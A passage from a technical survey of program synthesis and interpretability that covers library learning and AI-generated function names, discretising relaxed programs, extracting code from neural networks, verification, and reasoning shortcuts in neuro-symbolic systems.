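That sum weighs the library against one average program, whereas the usual library-learning objective weighs it against all the programs together. With 250 programs, a function that shortens the average program by a given amount therefore counts 250 times as much under the usual objective. So a compression system may well go past the level of detail that people have words for, and produce functions that are useful but hard to name. However, Wong and colleagues measured which words people use and did not ask anyone to read code.

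In *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design*, Kovačič, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out that the shortest code is often unreadable, as in Perl golf, where programmers compete to write the shortest possible Perl program. Their system, Librarian, rewrites groups of Python programs to share a library. It measures the length of code by how improbable the code is under a language model, so a conventional line can take fewer bits than a shorter but stranger one.

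To test this measure, the researchers took 19 cases with two rewrites each, and four judges chose the one they preferred. The choices agreed best with the language-model measure, although a plain token count also did reasonably well. This is weak evidence about readability, because the judges were members of the research team, though they didn't know the scores, and were told to care most about whether the functions were reusable.

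Compression doesn't always produce functions worth having. On collections of 30 competition programs, Librarian reduced the number of tokens by about a third, but 38% of its library functions had only one use. A function with one use rarely saves tokens, and the reader has to look elsewhere for code that could have stayed where it was.

### Names written by a language model

In *LILO*, Grand, Wong and colleagues (2023) tried to solve the naming problem with a language model. For each task, their system, also called LILO, takes a short English description and input-output examples. A language model, OpenAI's Codex, writes candidate programs, and an enumerative search looks for others. Stitch then extracts up to ten functions from the solutions and gives them labels such as `fn_42`.

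A further step, AutoDoc, prompts another language model to name and describe each function, giving it up to ten examples of the function's use. AutoDoc processes the functions in order, so later prompts include the names already chosen. For instance, Stitch extracted the expression "*a* or *e* or *i* or *o* or *u*", and AutoDoc named it `vowel_regex`. A later function uses "not `vowel_regex`", which AutoDoc interpreted as a consonant, naming the function `replace_consonant_with_substring`.

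Grand and colleagues tested LILO on editing words, answering questions about scenes of coloured objects, and drawing shapes. The table gives the percentage of test tasks solved, averaged over three runs.

| Version | Word editing | Scenes | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, no library | 76.1 | 88.7 | 32.1 |
| Language model, unnamed functions | 53.2 | 85.8 | 21.0 |
| Language model, functions named by AutoDoc | 62.9 | 88.0 | 21.0 |
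| Language model and enumerative search, no library | 76.6 | 96.4 | 37.8 |
| Full LILO | 77.1 | 96.8 | 49.0 |

The unnamed functions shortened the code but made the language model perform worse in all three domains, most clearly in word editing, where its score fell by 23 points. (The 30.6-point drop given in the paper's text is the difference between the best runs.) Grand and colleagues suggest that rewriting the example programs with labels like `fn_42` in effect obfuscated the code.

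AutoDoc recovered 9.7 points in word editing, less than half of what the model had lost. The gain of 2.3 points on scenes is much smaller than the variation between runs, and there was no gain in drawing. The language model did no better with a named library than with no library in any of the three domains. The full system did best on average in all three, but it also uses enumerative search, which ignores names. Grand and colleagues did not test the full system without AutoDoc, so AutoDoc's contribution to that system is unknown.

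They also say that AutoDoc makes libraries easier for people to read, and `vowel_regex` is very likely clearer than `fn_42`. But they again relied on their own inspection of the libraries, and did not measure whether people understood programs better with the names.

### Names that are wrong

A bad name can be worse than none, because a reader who trusts it won't look at the definition. Grand and colleagues report several unclear or incorrect names in the drawing library. One function draws a polygon with any number of sides, but AutoDoc called it `turtle_loop_move_rotate`, which describes how it works rather than what it draws. Another draws a polygon whose sides are all two units long. AutoDoc called it `double_length_loop_move_rotate` and described the length as doubling with each step, which would produce an expanding spiral.

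Grand and colleagues also found that AutoDoc sometimes repeats an idea from one description in others where it doesn't apply. The word-editing library, which they print in full, has an example that they don't mention. Many of its functions split a word using the pattern `'.'`, which matches any character in this language, so the result is a list of single letters. Six of the ten descriptions incorrectly give full stops as the separator.

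The printed scene library also has two functions that are easy to confuse. `filter_by_material` keeps the objects made of whatever material the program specifies. `filter_objects_by_material` has much the same description, but it always keeps the metal objects. The difference is obvious from its one-line definition, which includes the word "metal".

A more serious error, and one that is harder to spot, involves two functions, `filter_by_color` and `filter_objects_by_color`. Their descriptions both say that they return the objects of a specified colour. The first does so. The second goes through the objects one at a time, and at each step it replaces every object of the wrong colour with the current one. This leaves only objects of the right colour as long as there is at least one. But if the scene contains a red cube and a blue ball, and the function is used to find green objects, the result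 will contain one of those two objects when it should be empty. The function presumably entered the library because it gave the right answers on the training examples, and its name describes that use rather than its exact behaviour.

AutoDoc used GPT-3.5 Turbo for these experiments. The model could decline to name a function if it couldn't produce a good name, but it never did. A current model would probably make fewer mistakes, but the procedure would still have no step that compares the name with the function's behaviour. A builder could add a simple one by asking a person or a second model to predict outputs from the name and description alone, and then running the function to compare. For the colour filter, the test inputs would have to include a scene with no matching object.

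### A language learned from nothing

Every function in these libraries is ultimately defined in terms of operations designed by people. *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* presents a system without such definitions, the Neural Language Interpreter. Its programs are sequences of numbered tokens from a vocabulary of 512. One neural network takes a few input-output examples and produces a program. A second network, the interpreter, runs the program one token at a time, using the current list and the next token to produce a new list. A skip token leaves the list unchanged, and the other tokens get their meanings from training the two networks together.

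In the list-shifting experiment, the system trained on left shifts of one to five places. The paper prints the programs the system learned, along with one for a shift of eight that the system found later by gradient search. Token 231 shifts a list by one place and token 476 shifts it by two.

| Shift | Program | Tokens used | Fewest needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 231 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 231 231 | 2 | 1 |
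| 3 | 231 231 231 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 231 476 231 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 231 476 476 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | 231 231 231 231 476 476 | 6 | 4 |

The last column assumes that 476 shifts by two wherever it appears. This is reasonable because the interpreter receives only the current list and the token, not the token's position in the program. Four of the six programs are therefore longer than they need to be. For example, the program for a shift of eight uses six tokens, although four uses of 476 would be enough.

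### Penalising the vocabulary

The programs are longer than necessary partly because the training objective doesn't penalise their length. It penalises the number of distinct tokens that appear in a batch of training examples. During training, each place in each program has a probability for every token. If token *k* has probability *p* at a given place, then it is absent from that place with probability 1 − *p*. Multiplying these values over all the places in the batch gives the chance that the token never appears, if the places are treated as independent. The penalty adds up the chance that each token appears at least once:

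penalty = sum over tokens *k* of [1 − product over places of (1 − *p*)]

In the paper's appendix, a token that is certain to appear somewhere in the program adds 1 to the penalty, and using it again adds nothing. The formula in the main text counts a token separately for each position in the program, which would also discourage long programs slightly. Anyone reimplementing the system should check which version the code uses.

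The five training shifts show how this differs from a length penalty. Leaving out the skip token, these are some of the languages the system could have learned:

| Language | Distinct tokens | Total length of the five programs |
|---|---|---|
| A separate token for each shift | 5 | 5 |
| Tokens for one and two places, shortest programs | 2 | 9 |
| Tokens for one and two places, as learned | 2 | 12 |
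| A token for one place only | 1 | 15 |

A length penalty would favour the first language, which is useless for a shift of eight because its training programs never combine tokens. A vocabulary penalty favours the last language, whose programs are long but easy to decode, and does not distinguish between the middle two. Readers have fewer meanings to work out when the vocabulary is small and fewer steps to follow when programs are short.

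The vocabulary penalty resembles the penalty on the library in library learning, but it counts only the operations, not how complicated each one is. The operations are defined in the interpreter's weights, which add nothing to the penalty, so a token that sorted a list would be penalised the same as one that moved it by a single place. The penalty would also be lowest if every program consisted of the same token. The paper gives it a weight of only 0.00001, so that correct outputs matter far more.

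### How much the penalty helps

The system reached 99% on longer shifts with gradient search, and the paper includes two other tests on unfamiliar tasks. In one, the system trained on shifts of seven, eight and nine places and then had to shift by one, two or three. It got 100% right with gradient search and 0% without it. In the other, it trained on more than 20 single operations, such as reversing a list, and then had to combine them. It got 91% right, compared with 17% for its first guesses and 29% for the best competing method.

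Average accuracy over the three tests fell from 97% to between 1% and 5% when the programs or the interpreter's intermediate results were no longer discrete, or when the interpreter no longer ran tokens one after another. Removing the skip token reduced it to 24%, while removing the vocabulary penalty caused only a small drop. The penalty helped the system discover a smaller step when it had seen only long shifts, but made no difference on the longer shifts. The system's ability to generalise therefore comes mainly from running discrete steps in sequence, and the penalty adds little.

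The results were more mixed on DeepCoder, the benchmark of list-processing programs. The system did better than a similar one without step-by-step execution when the test programs were longer or combined operations in new ways. It did worse when the programs used familiar types of operation in a new order, or extended an operation it had already learned. The language is also limited in that programs can't branch and tokens can't take arguments, which rules out a general "shift by *k*" operation.

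### What a reader can recover without names

Readers can decode the shift programs because they already know what each program does. The first program shows that 231 means a shift of one place. The program for a shift of four contains 231 twice, so 476 must account for the other two places, and the programs for five and eight confirm this. The paper prints learned programs only for this task, so it provides no evidence on how easy the tokens would be to decode in a richer domain such as DeepCoder.

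A reader who doesn't know a program's purpose can still see how many steps it has, which steps repeat, and which other programs share them. To find out what a token does, the reader has to run it. Running 231 by itself on a list of different numbers would show that everything moves one place to the left. But the interpreter is a neural network, so it may treat untested lists differently. At test time it also runs a relaxed program, so the printed tokens may not exactly describe what it computes.

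A reader can work out what an unnamed function in a DreamCoder or Stitch library does by replacing it with its definition, and continuing until only the original operations remain. This can be slow, as with the 32 calls of the sorting program, but the result is exact and covers every input. Anyone who carefully traces the definition of LILO's colour filter can see its fault. If a token in the Neural Language Interpreter had the same fault, a reader would discover it only by happening to test a list that triggered it.

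## Turning the trained model into the code it runs

The Neural Language Interpreter still runs a relaxed program after training, so the tokens it prints only approximate what runs. *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* explains that choosing a single token for each position could make the final program behave differently from the one the search optimised. Most other systems convert the relaxed program into ordinary code and run that.

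Researchers call the difference in behaviour between the relaxed and discrete versions of a program the *discretisation gap*. If people use the discrete program, the code describes exactly what runs, but accuracy changes and usually falls. Keeping the relaxed program avoids this change, but the code then describes a different program from the one that runs.

### From weights to a program

The conversion has six steps:

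1. Round each relaxed choice, so that the option with the largest weight gets 1 and the others get 0.
2. Run the resulting program on inputs that played no part in training.
3. Compare its outputs with the right answers and with the relaxed model's outputs.
4. Delete dead code.
5. Simplify what is left.
6. Repeat the comparison, because deleting and simplifying can both introduce errors.

Equal accuracy doesn't show that the code describes the model, because two models that are each right 90% of the time can disagree on as many as 20% of inputs.

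Here is a case where rounding goes wrong. A one-line program receives two numbers, *a* and *b*, and the right answer is *a* plus a fifth of *b*. The line can add, subtract, multiply or copy *a*, as in ROAP. No discrete program in that language can divide, but a relaxed one can, as with the doubled symbols. Training can therefore reach zero error by putting a weight of 0.6 on addition and 0.4 on subtraction:

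0.6 × (*a* + *b*) + 0.4 × (*a* − *b*) = *a* + 0.2*b*

Rounding then selects addition.

| *a* | *b* | Right answer | Relaxed model | Rounded program, *a* + *b* | Copying *a* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 3 |
| 2 | 10 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 2 |
| 6 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 11 | 6 |
| Mean squared error | | | 0 | 32 | 2 |

Copying is the best of the four instructions, but training gave it no weight. Subtraction has the second-largest weight, but trying it wouldn't help either, since its error is 72.

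*Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2026) separates the possible causes of a bad result. The training gap, the amount by which the trained model falls short of the best relaxed model, is 0 here. The relaxation gap, the best relaxed model's error minus the best discrete model's, is −2. It can't be positive, because the relaxed models include all the discrete ones. The discretisation gap, the error added by rounding the trained model, is 32. The three gaps add up to 30, the amount by which the rounded program is worse than copying. Training has already succeeded in this example, so more of it would not help, and the language needs a way to divide.

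A builder can measure only the discretisation gap directly, because nobody knows the best relaxed or discrete model for a real task. The gap can be negative, when rounding improves the model. Even a gap of zero doesn't mean that rounding has found the best discrete program.

### Mixtures that rounding can't settle

Some of Gaunt and colleagues' failed runs on the NAND gate ended with weights that were harder to round than 0.6 and 0.4. In one that they illustrate, the input to the first gate was split equally between two wires, so there was no largest weight to round to. Their linear programming method had a similar problem when they allowed fractional values, because a fractional solution can't be written as source code or run on new inputs. One remedy is branch and bound, which takes an undecided choice, solves the problem again with each option fixed in turn, and discards the branches that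 can't lead to a better answer.

When only a few choices remain undecided, a builder can use a simpler method and test every combination. Ten choices between two options each give 1,024 programs, which a computer can test on the training data in moments. Some of the undecided choices won't matter, because they are on lines that the output never uses.

Long programs are more exposed to rounding errors. A 30-line ROAP program has 90 choices, three on each line. Even if the leading option had a weight of 0.99 for every choice, a program sampled from the weights would match the rounded program in all 90 choices only 40% of the time. Spare lines help the search, but rounding can change the result at each one that feeds the output.

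*Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* also cites Kim, who splits the discretisation gap into two parts. The selection gap comes from replacing a mixture of operations with a single one. The computation gap comes from running that operation on discrete values instead of fractions. ROAP has only a selection gap, because addition and multiplication work the same way in its relaxed and discrete programs.

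The symbols may also need adjusting after rounding, because the network may have fitted them to a mixture. The builder can do this by keeping the rounded program fixed and training the network a little longer.

### Making the choices sharper during training

The gap shrinks if the weights are already close to 0 and 1 when training ends. *Gumbel-softmax*, the sampling method in ROAP and the Neural Language Interpreter, provides a way to push them there. Each option has an adjustable score. At each training step, the method adds random noise to the scores, divides by a number *T* called the temperature, and turns the results into weights that add up to 1:

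```
weight of k = exp((score_k + noise_k) / T)
              / sum over options j of exp((score_j + noise_j) / T)
```

The noise comes from the Gumbel distribution, which has a convenient property. The option with the highest noisy score is a fair random draw from the probabilities that the scores would give without noise at *T* = 1. The temperature controls how strongly the winner dominates. For two options whose noisy scores differ by 1, the weights on the higher one are:

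| Temperature | 8 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

Designers usually start with a high temperature, so that the search can explore mixtures, and lower it as training proceeds, which is called *annealing*. In the Neural Language Interpreter, the temperature for choosing program tokens falls from 8 to 0.5 and stays there, which leaves some mixing wherever two scores are close.

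Lowering the temperature too quickly ruins training. In the list-shifting experiment, which had 100,000 training steps, *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* reports 0% accuracy on familiar shifts when the temperature reached its final value in 1,000 steps, 41% when it took 5,000 steps, and 100% when it took 10,000 or more.

In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) restricted the transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, so that a trained model can be converted directly into code. Each attention head, which moves information between positions in a sequence, must read particular named variables and follow a rule for which positions match. Other parts must work as lookup tables. They trained the model with annealing, using Gumbel-softmax to relax these choices, and rounded at the end to get a discrete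 model. A fixed procedure then translates that model into Python.

Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, measured how much accuracy such a model can lose when it is converted to code. On an addition task, the relaxed model got 90.50% of complete answers right after 71 passes through the data. The program extracted at that point got 14.16%, even though it was scored slightly more leniently, with filler positions ignored.

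That comparison comes from early in a run of 500 passes. If the run spread the usual schedule, from 3.0 down to 0.01, over its whole length, the temperature was still about 1.3 and many choices were probably far from settled. By the end of the run, accuracy had fallen to 56.12%, which is about four times what the early extraction gave but well below the relaxed model's peak. Annealing therefore made the final program much better, but making the program discrete still reduced accuracy. Much of that loss now happened during training, where a builder can see it. A builder who saves several versions during training should choose between them by the score of the extracted program, because the relaxed score would have favoured the version that loses the most accuracy when extracted.

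Results also vary widely between runs. In the double histogram task, the model must report, for each value in a list, how many different values occur as often as that one. With improved training data, all five of Lee and colleagues' runs passed 99.89% accuracy while the model was relaxed. Only one still had 100% at the end, and the worst had 32.0%.

Another way to narrow the gap is to run discrete choices throughout training. *Mind the Gap* (2025) does this for networks of logic gates with a *straight-through estimator*. When the network computes an output, each gate runs only the operation with the highest score after noise is added. The gradients used to adjust the scores come from the soft mixture, because a hard choice has no useful gradient. Errors are therefore measured on discrete networks, but the gradients belong to a slightly different function. This bias is one reason the Neural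 Language Interpreter doesn't use the estimator. Because of the noise, training also runs operations that the final network won't use, so a builder still has to measure the gap.

### Deleting and simplifying

Some programs can be shortened without a length penalty. Gaunt and colleagues present one of the full adders they trained with spare gates, and show that several of its gates can be removed without changing the output. The circuit takes three bits, so anyone can check each deletion on all eight possible inputs.

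Tracing back from the output misses lines that cancel out. To find those, a tool can replace a line with one of its own arguments, run the program again, and keep the replacement if the outputs stay the same. It has to make these replacements one at a time, because if two lines compute the same condition and a third checks whether either is true, it can remove one of the two but not both. If the tool tests only a sample of inputs, code that handles a rare case, such as an empty list, will look dead when the sample has no such case.

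Simplifying code can help a reader more than deleting it. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents MIPS, a system that extracts Python from small recurrent networks, which process a list one item at a time and keep a memory between items. For a network that adds up the last five numbers, the paper prints the code with and without simplification. The unsimplified program has five variables with starting values such as 198, −11 and 483, and lines such as `next_b = b-c-d-e+x+480`. In the simplified program, the variables hold the last five inputs, and the program returns their sum.

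Both versions give the right answers and are almost the same length, so a penalty on lines of code would barely distinguish them, even though one is obvious and the other takes a page of algebra to understand. MIPS makes most of this improvement in readability before it writes any code. It rewrites the network's memory in different coordinates, which leaves the outputs unchanged. It also rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number, which can change the outputs slightly, so the code needs testing.

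### How to test whether two programs agree

Tang and Ellis check a ROAP program on the true symbols using only the samples in their test data. This is weaker than a proof, because two programs can agree on those samples and differ on others.

The difference is probably small for ROAP. Its programs are polynomials, and three symbols with ten possible values each have only 1,000 combinations. If two polynomials agree exactly on all 1,000, and neither raises any symbol to the tenth power or higher, they are the same polynomial. A 30-line program could contain higher powers, so the safest check is to expand both polynomials and compare their coefficients. Both checks need a known target. With real data, the builder can compare the code only with the examples and the relaxed model.

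For programs with more complicated inputs, a random sample can miss errors. One of Lee and colleagues' programs labels each value in a list with the number of times it occurs. It got every answer right on its test set, but given seven 4s it answers six instead of seven. The code shows that the program counts to seven correctly but then has to choose from a list of possible answers that stops at six, because no training example needed a seven.

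Lee and colleagues then ran a similar model on all 335,922 lists of one to seven values drawn from six symbols. It got 42 wrong, or about one in 8,000. A test on 2,000 lists chosen uniformly at random from that set would miss all 42 errors more than three-quarters of the time. After they added training examples with larger counts, five retrained models got every list right.

When there are too many inputs to test individually, a logic solver can search for a failure. Lee and colleagues used existing software that translates the program and the task's requirements into conditions for the solver Z3, which looks for an input that breaks the requirements. They accepted a failure only if running the Python code confirmed it. If Z3 finds no such input, the program is correct for inputs of the size checked, provided the translation is accurate.

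The time Z3 needs grows quickly with input length. For double histogram, it took about 100 minutes on inputs of length seven and hadn't finished length eight after eight hours, so the researchers ran the program on every input of length eight instead. Of their nine selected models, only three had no known errors on short inputs. A program for reversing lists, which scored 99.79% on complete answers, fails on a list of three values.

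MIPS extracted an 11-line program that adds binary numbers by carrying, much as people do on paper. Michaud and colleagues used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, to prove that the method correctly adds any two binary numbers of any length. The proof doesn't cover the network the code came from, which could still make mistakes on longer numbers, so the guarantee applies only if people use the code instead of the network.

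### Code from ordinary networks

Friedman and colleagues restrict the model to a form that can be written as code, so training always yields a program. MIPS and its successors start with an unrestricted network and try to recover a program from it.

MIPS first looks for the smallest recurrent network that learns the task perfectly. It then groups the states of the network's memory into clusters. The binary adder has four clusters, one for each combination of the current output bit and the carry bit. MIPS labels each cluster with bits or whole numbers, which lets it write the network's behaviour as a lookup table, and then searches for a short formula that reproduces the table.

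The method produced fully accurate code for 32 of 62 tasks. Michaud and colleagues had excluded tasks that the networks failed to learn, so in the other 30 the network had learned the task but the method failed to extract accurate code from it. In some, noise put a few wrong entries in the lookup table, and no simple formula fits a table with errors. In others, such as finding the most common number in a list, the network's memory held continuous quantities that don't form clusters.

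*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) extracts programs from small but otherwise ordinary transformers. RASP is a language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. The method first translates the whole network into a RASP-like program, which is exact if the network's layer normalisation operations behave linearly. Every path through the network gets its own variables, so the program can be very long. For the task of finding the most frequent character in a string, a one-layer network became 56 lines and a four-layer network became 16,201,616 lines.

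The method then removes every part that has little effect on the output. Both programs shrank to three lines. The program for this task counts how often each character occurs and outputs the most common one.

Line counts somewhat understate the complexity of these programs, because a line can contain a large matrix or a learned function. The method replaces these with named operations where it can, such as "select the matching token". The program for sorting numbers still contains an unnamed function, and the researchers worked out what it does from its outputs for twelve sample inputs.

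A program passes if it makes the same predictions as the network on at least 90% of inputs. An input counts as a match only if the two agree at every scored position, which is a strict test for long sequences. But a program that passes may still differ from the network on up to one input in ten, and choosing the shortest one tends to lower agreement towards 90%.

| Work | Starting point | Tasks that gave code | Length of code | Test of the code |
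|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman and colleagues | Restricted transformer | All 7 algorithmic tasks, 5 with over 99% accuracy per position | About 300 lines for a sorting program | Direct translation of the rounded model |
| Lee and colleagues | Restricted transformer | All 9, 3 with no known errors on short inputs | Over 2,000 lines for ranking by frequency | Sampled tests, Z3 and running every short input |
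| Michaud and colleagues | Ordinary recurrent network | 32 of 62 | 11 and 14 lines in two printed examples | 100% accuracy on the task |
| Huang and colleagues | Ordinary transformer | 17 of 28 | 3 lines for the most frequent character | Same predictions on at least 90% of inputs |

Restricting the model guarantees that it can be turned into code, but makes it less accurate. Ordinary transformers did better than Friedman and colleagues' restricted ones on most of the algorithmic tasks, by more than 50 percentage points in the hardest setting. Extraction doesn't change how the model is trained and can produce much shorter code, but it often fails.

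Huang and colleagues' method worked on 17 of the 22 tasks where the network could handle inputs longer than those it had trained on, and on none of the six where it couldn't. They argue that networks that can't handle longer inputs probably rely on patchy rules that no short program captures. That is plausible, although the method also failed on five tasks where the network did handle longer inputs. If they are right, extraction gives readable code mainly for networks that already behave regularly, and none for the erratic ones that people have most reason to inspect.

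If a restricted transformer is erratic, the code it is converted into is erratic too. In Friedman and colleagues' sorting program, one attention head attends to a 1 for early positions and to a 4 for most later ones. The researchers concede that such programs can be complicated and unintuitive. Those 300 lines also leave out the table of numerical weights used to compute the answer from the variables.

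Lee and colleagues show how much that table can affect a program's output. Their frequency-ranking program should turn the list 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4 into 4, 3, 1, but it returns 4, 4, 1. For the second position, before the count of 4s is included, 3 scores 15.894 and 4 scores 15.797. The program correctly counts four 4s, but the weights on that count subtract 8.584 from the score for 3 and only 1.445 from the score for 4, so it outputs 4 again. Every line and weight can be inspected, and the researchers could explain this answer, but they could not work out the program's overall method from its more than 2,000 lines.

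## Checking that the symbols mean what they seem to mean

Lee and colleagues' programs received lists of ready-made symbols, so nobody had to check that a 4 in the input really was a 4. This check is necessary with photographs because the network may have learned a reasoning shortcut, like the network that reads every digit *n* as 9 − *n*.

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) explains the problem with an example from driving. A network processes a dashcam image and outputs two yes-or-no symbols, one for pedestrians and one for red lights. A hand-written rule stops the car if either is "yes". The network can learn to output "red light" whenever the image contains a pedestrian, and the car will still stop every time it should.

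Anyone who asks why the car stopped for a pedestrian will then be told, wrongly, that there was a red light. The error becomes dangerous if somebody reuses the network in an ambulance with a rule that lets it pass red lights in an emergency, because the ambulance would drive on towards the pedestrian.

More training images would not help, even if they included every combination of pedestrians and red lights. The network has to recognise when neither is present, because only then may the car go. But it can read each of the other three combinations as any of the three, and the car will still stop. That gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways of reading the images that always produce the right decision, and only one of them is correct. Marconato and Teso (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, formally linked such solutions to the optima of the training objective. A model can learn an incorrect reading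 even when training works perfectly, so better optimisation would not fix the problem.

### Counting the shortcuts in an addition problem

To count reasoning shortcuts, we need a definition that leaves out the details of the network. Let *s* be the true symbols behind an input, and let α be the relabelling that the network applies to them, so that the program *z* receives α(*s*). The relabelling fits the training data if

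*z*(α(*s*)) = *z*(*s*) for every combination *s* in the training data

The correct relabelling leaves every symbol as it is. Any other relabelling that fits is a reasoning shortcut, so the number of shortcuts is one less than the number of relabellings that fit. This count includes only consistent relabellings, but a network can also mix several, for example by calling half of all pedestrians red lights.

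Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, give a small example with pictures of the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3. The network processes each picture separately and outputs a number from 0 to 3. The training data contain only two facts: the pictures of 0 and 3 add up to 3, and so do the pictures of 1 and 2. If each digit must get a different number, eight relabellings fit:

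| | Picture of 0 | Picture of 1 | Picture of 2 | Picture of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Shortcut 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Shortcut 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Shortcut 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Shortcut 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Shortcut 5 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Shortcut 6 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Shortcut 7 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

If two digits may share a number, there are 16 possible assignments, because four ordered pairs of numbers add up to 3 and each sum can use any of them.

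Additional training data can remove some or all of the shortcuts. The next table shows how many relabellings, including the correct one, still fit after adding one kind of information to the two sums.

| Added information | All numbers different | Sharing allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 16 |
| Product of each pair | 4 | 4 |
| Which picture in each pair shows the larger number | 2 | 4 |
| A third sum, 0 + 1 = 1 | 2 | 2 |
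| A label for the picture of 1 | 2 | 4 |
| First number minus second, for each pair | 1 | 1 |

(Takemura and colleagues say that the label for the picture of 1 reduces the eight relabellings to four. Four is the number that remain when sharing is allowed, and only two of those use four different numbers.)

The products help less than the differences because multiplication, like addition, ignores order, so swapping the two pictures in a pair changes neither answer. Marconato and colleagues overlook this in a similar example, where a model must give both the sum and the product of 4 and 5, and of 3 and 2. A network that reads every 4 as a 5 and every 5 as a 4 gets all four answers right, but they say that only the correct relabelling fits. A builder who adds tasks to establish what the symbols mean should therefore choose ones whose answers change when the symbols are swapped, since even a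 large number of tasks that ignore order would leave the same shortcut.

The number of shortcuts also depends on which relabellings the network can produce. In another of Marconato and colleagues' examples, the task is to decide whether two handwritten bits differ. A network that processes both bits together has 15 shortcuts, even when the training data include all four combinations. If it processes each bit separately, in the same way, the only shortcut is to read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0.

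### Checking a task before training

This kind of count requires no trained model, so someone with a hand-written program can do it before training. It does require a list of the symbol combinations that the training data will contain.

Takemura and colleagues show that checking whether any two symbols could trade places isn't enough, because rearranging three or more at once may still satisfy every rule. In their example, three pictures stand for 0, 1 and 2, and each must be one more than the picture before it, with 0 following 2. Swapping any two numbers breaks a rule, but moving all three forward by one, so that 0, 1, 2 becomes 1, 2, 0, breaks none.

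Takemura and colleagues use a logic solver to search for every alternative relabelling. They prove that deciding whether a task has any shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large problem. Marconato and colleagues describe a tool called countrss that estimates the number of shortcuts instead of listing them.

Automatic analysis of shortcuts can go wrong when symbols have different types, such as colour and shape, as they often do in real tasks. Takemura and colleagues classify shortcuts by symmetry, meaning changes of label that turn one solution into another. Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, points out that their definition assumes all symbols share one set of values. In a benchmark with colours, shapes, materials and sizes, padding the smaller sets of values to fit this assumption made 90.91% of pairs of solutions appear unrelated by any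 symmetry. When Xu let each symbol keep its own values, the figure was 0%. The padded result also depended on the order in which a configuration file listed the attributes.

### Shortcuts in trained systems

Even when a task has many shortcuts, a trained model may not learn any of them. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, tested this with DeepProbLog, a system that trains a network through a hand-written logic program. On addition of two handwritten digits, which has no shortcuts if the network processes each digit separately, its F1 score was 0.98 for outputs and 0.99 for symbols. When it only had to say whether the sum was odd or even, it scored 0.99 for outputs but 0.43 for symbols. On images of simple objects that a logical formula sorts into three classes, it scored 0.99 for outputs and 0.25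 for symbols.

The comparison between the two digit tasks is good evidence that the task caused the wrong symbols. Both tasks used the same kind of images and DeepProbLog had the correct rule in both, but the parity rule needs much less information about each digit. Marconato and colleagues list many other systems in which researchers have found shortcuts, including SATNet, whose perception and reasoning both use vectors of numbers instead of explicit symbols.

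Xu looked at individual images instead of average scores. After training ten models on each of several digit-arithmetic tasks, Xu found 94 cases in which the network gave the right output but misread the digits. All 94 involved multiplication by zero, where the network can misread the other digit and still get the right answer. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 behaved as zero had, all such cases involved multiplication by 7 instead.

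Most of these errors could have been ordinary misreadings that happened not to affect the output. If each model had made its usual misreadings independently, Xu would have expected 6.2 such cases per model, but observed 9.4. Training therefore seems to have added about 50% more. The errors were still rare, at 94 in 40,000 evaluations, but they occurred only where the output doesn't depend on a symbol, so a builder with few labels should check there first.

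### What people thought of the leaf labels

Both of those studies used images whose true symbols the researchers knew. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* includes a test on photographs of leaves, for which its researchers had to ask people for the symbols. The program, a decision tree taken from a plant database, identifies a species by the leaf's margin (edge), shape and texture. The researchers used a system called Scallop to train a network through this tree. They also prompted Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash for the same three labels and ran the same tree on its answers.

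They then selected leaves that the trained system identified correctly but the prompted model got wrong, and asked people recruited online to judge the trained network's labels. They reported agreement between judges as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| Label | Judged wrong | Agreement between judges |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 58.8% | 0.32 |
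| Shape | 60.0% | 0.34 |
| Texture | 46.7% | 0.05 |

The judges agreed so little about texture that its figure is almost meaningless. Their agreement on margin and shape was also low, but better than chance, and most of their judgements contradicted the network. These percentages don't estimate the network's error rate on all leaves, because the prompted model had failed on these photographs, so the features in them are probably hard to make out.

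Whether a label is wrong can depend on whether it is meant to describe the photograph or the species. In one of the printed examples, a folded leaf looks oblong, and Gemini labelled it oblong. The trained network labelled it elliptical, which is correct for the species but not for what the photograph shows. The network may have recognised the species in some other way and learned to output whichever label leads the tree to the right answer. If so, the decision tree contributes little, and its branches are not the reasons for the answer, because the network recognised the species before it produced the label.

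Errors in the program can force errors in the symbols. If the tree is wrong about a species, the network can reach the right answer only by giving a wrong label. The researchers call all such cases *symbol hallucination*, whether or not the program was at fault. They found the same pattern in a test on family relationships described in text, where the hand-written rules were incomplete. When only the trained system answered a question correctly, it never did so using entirely correct symbols. In a test on simple objects in images, 14% of such answers used entirely correct symbols.

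### Extra information in continuous symbols

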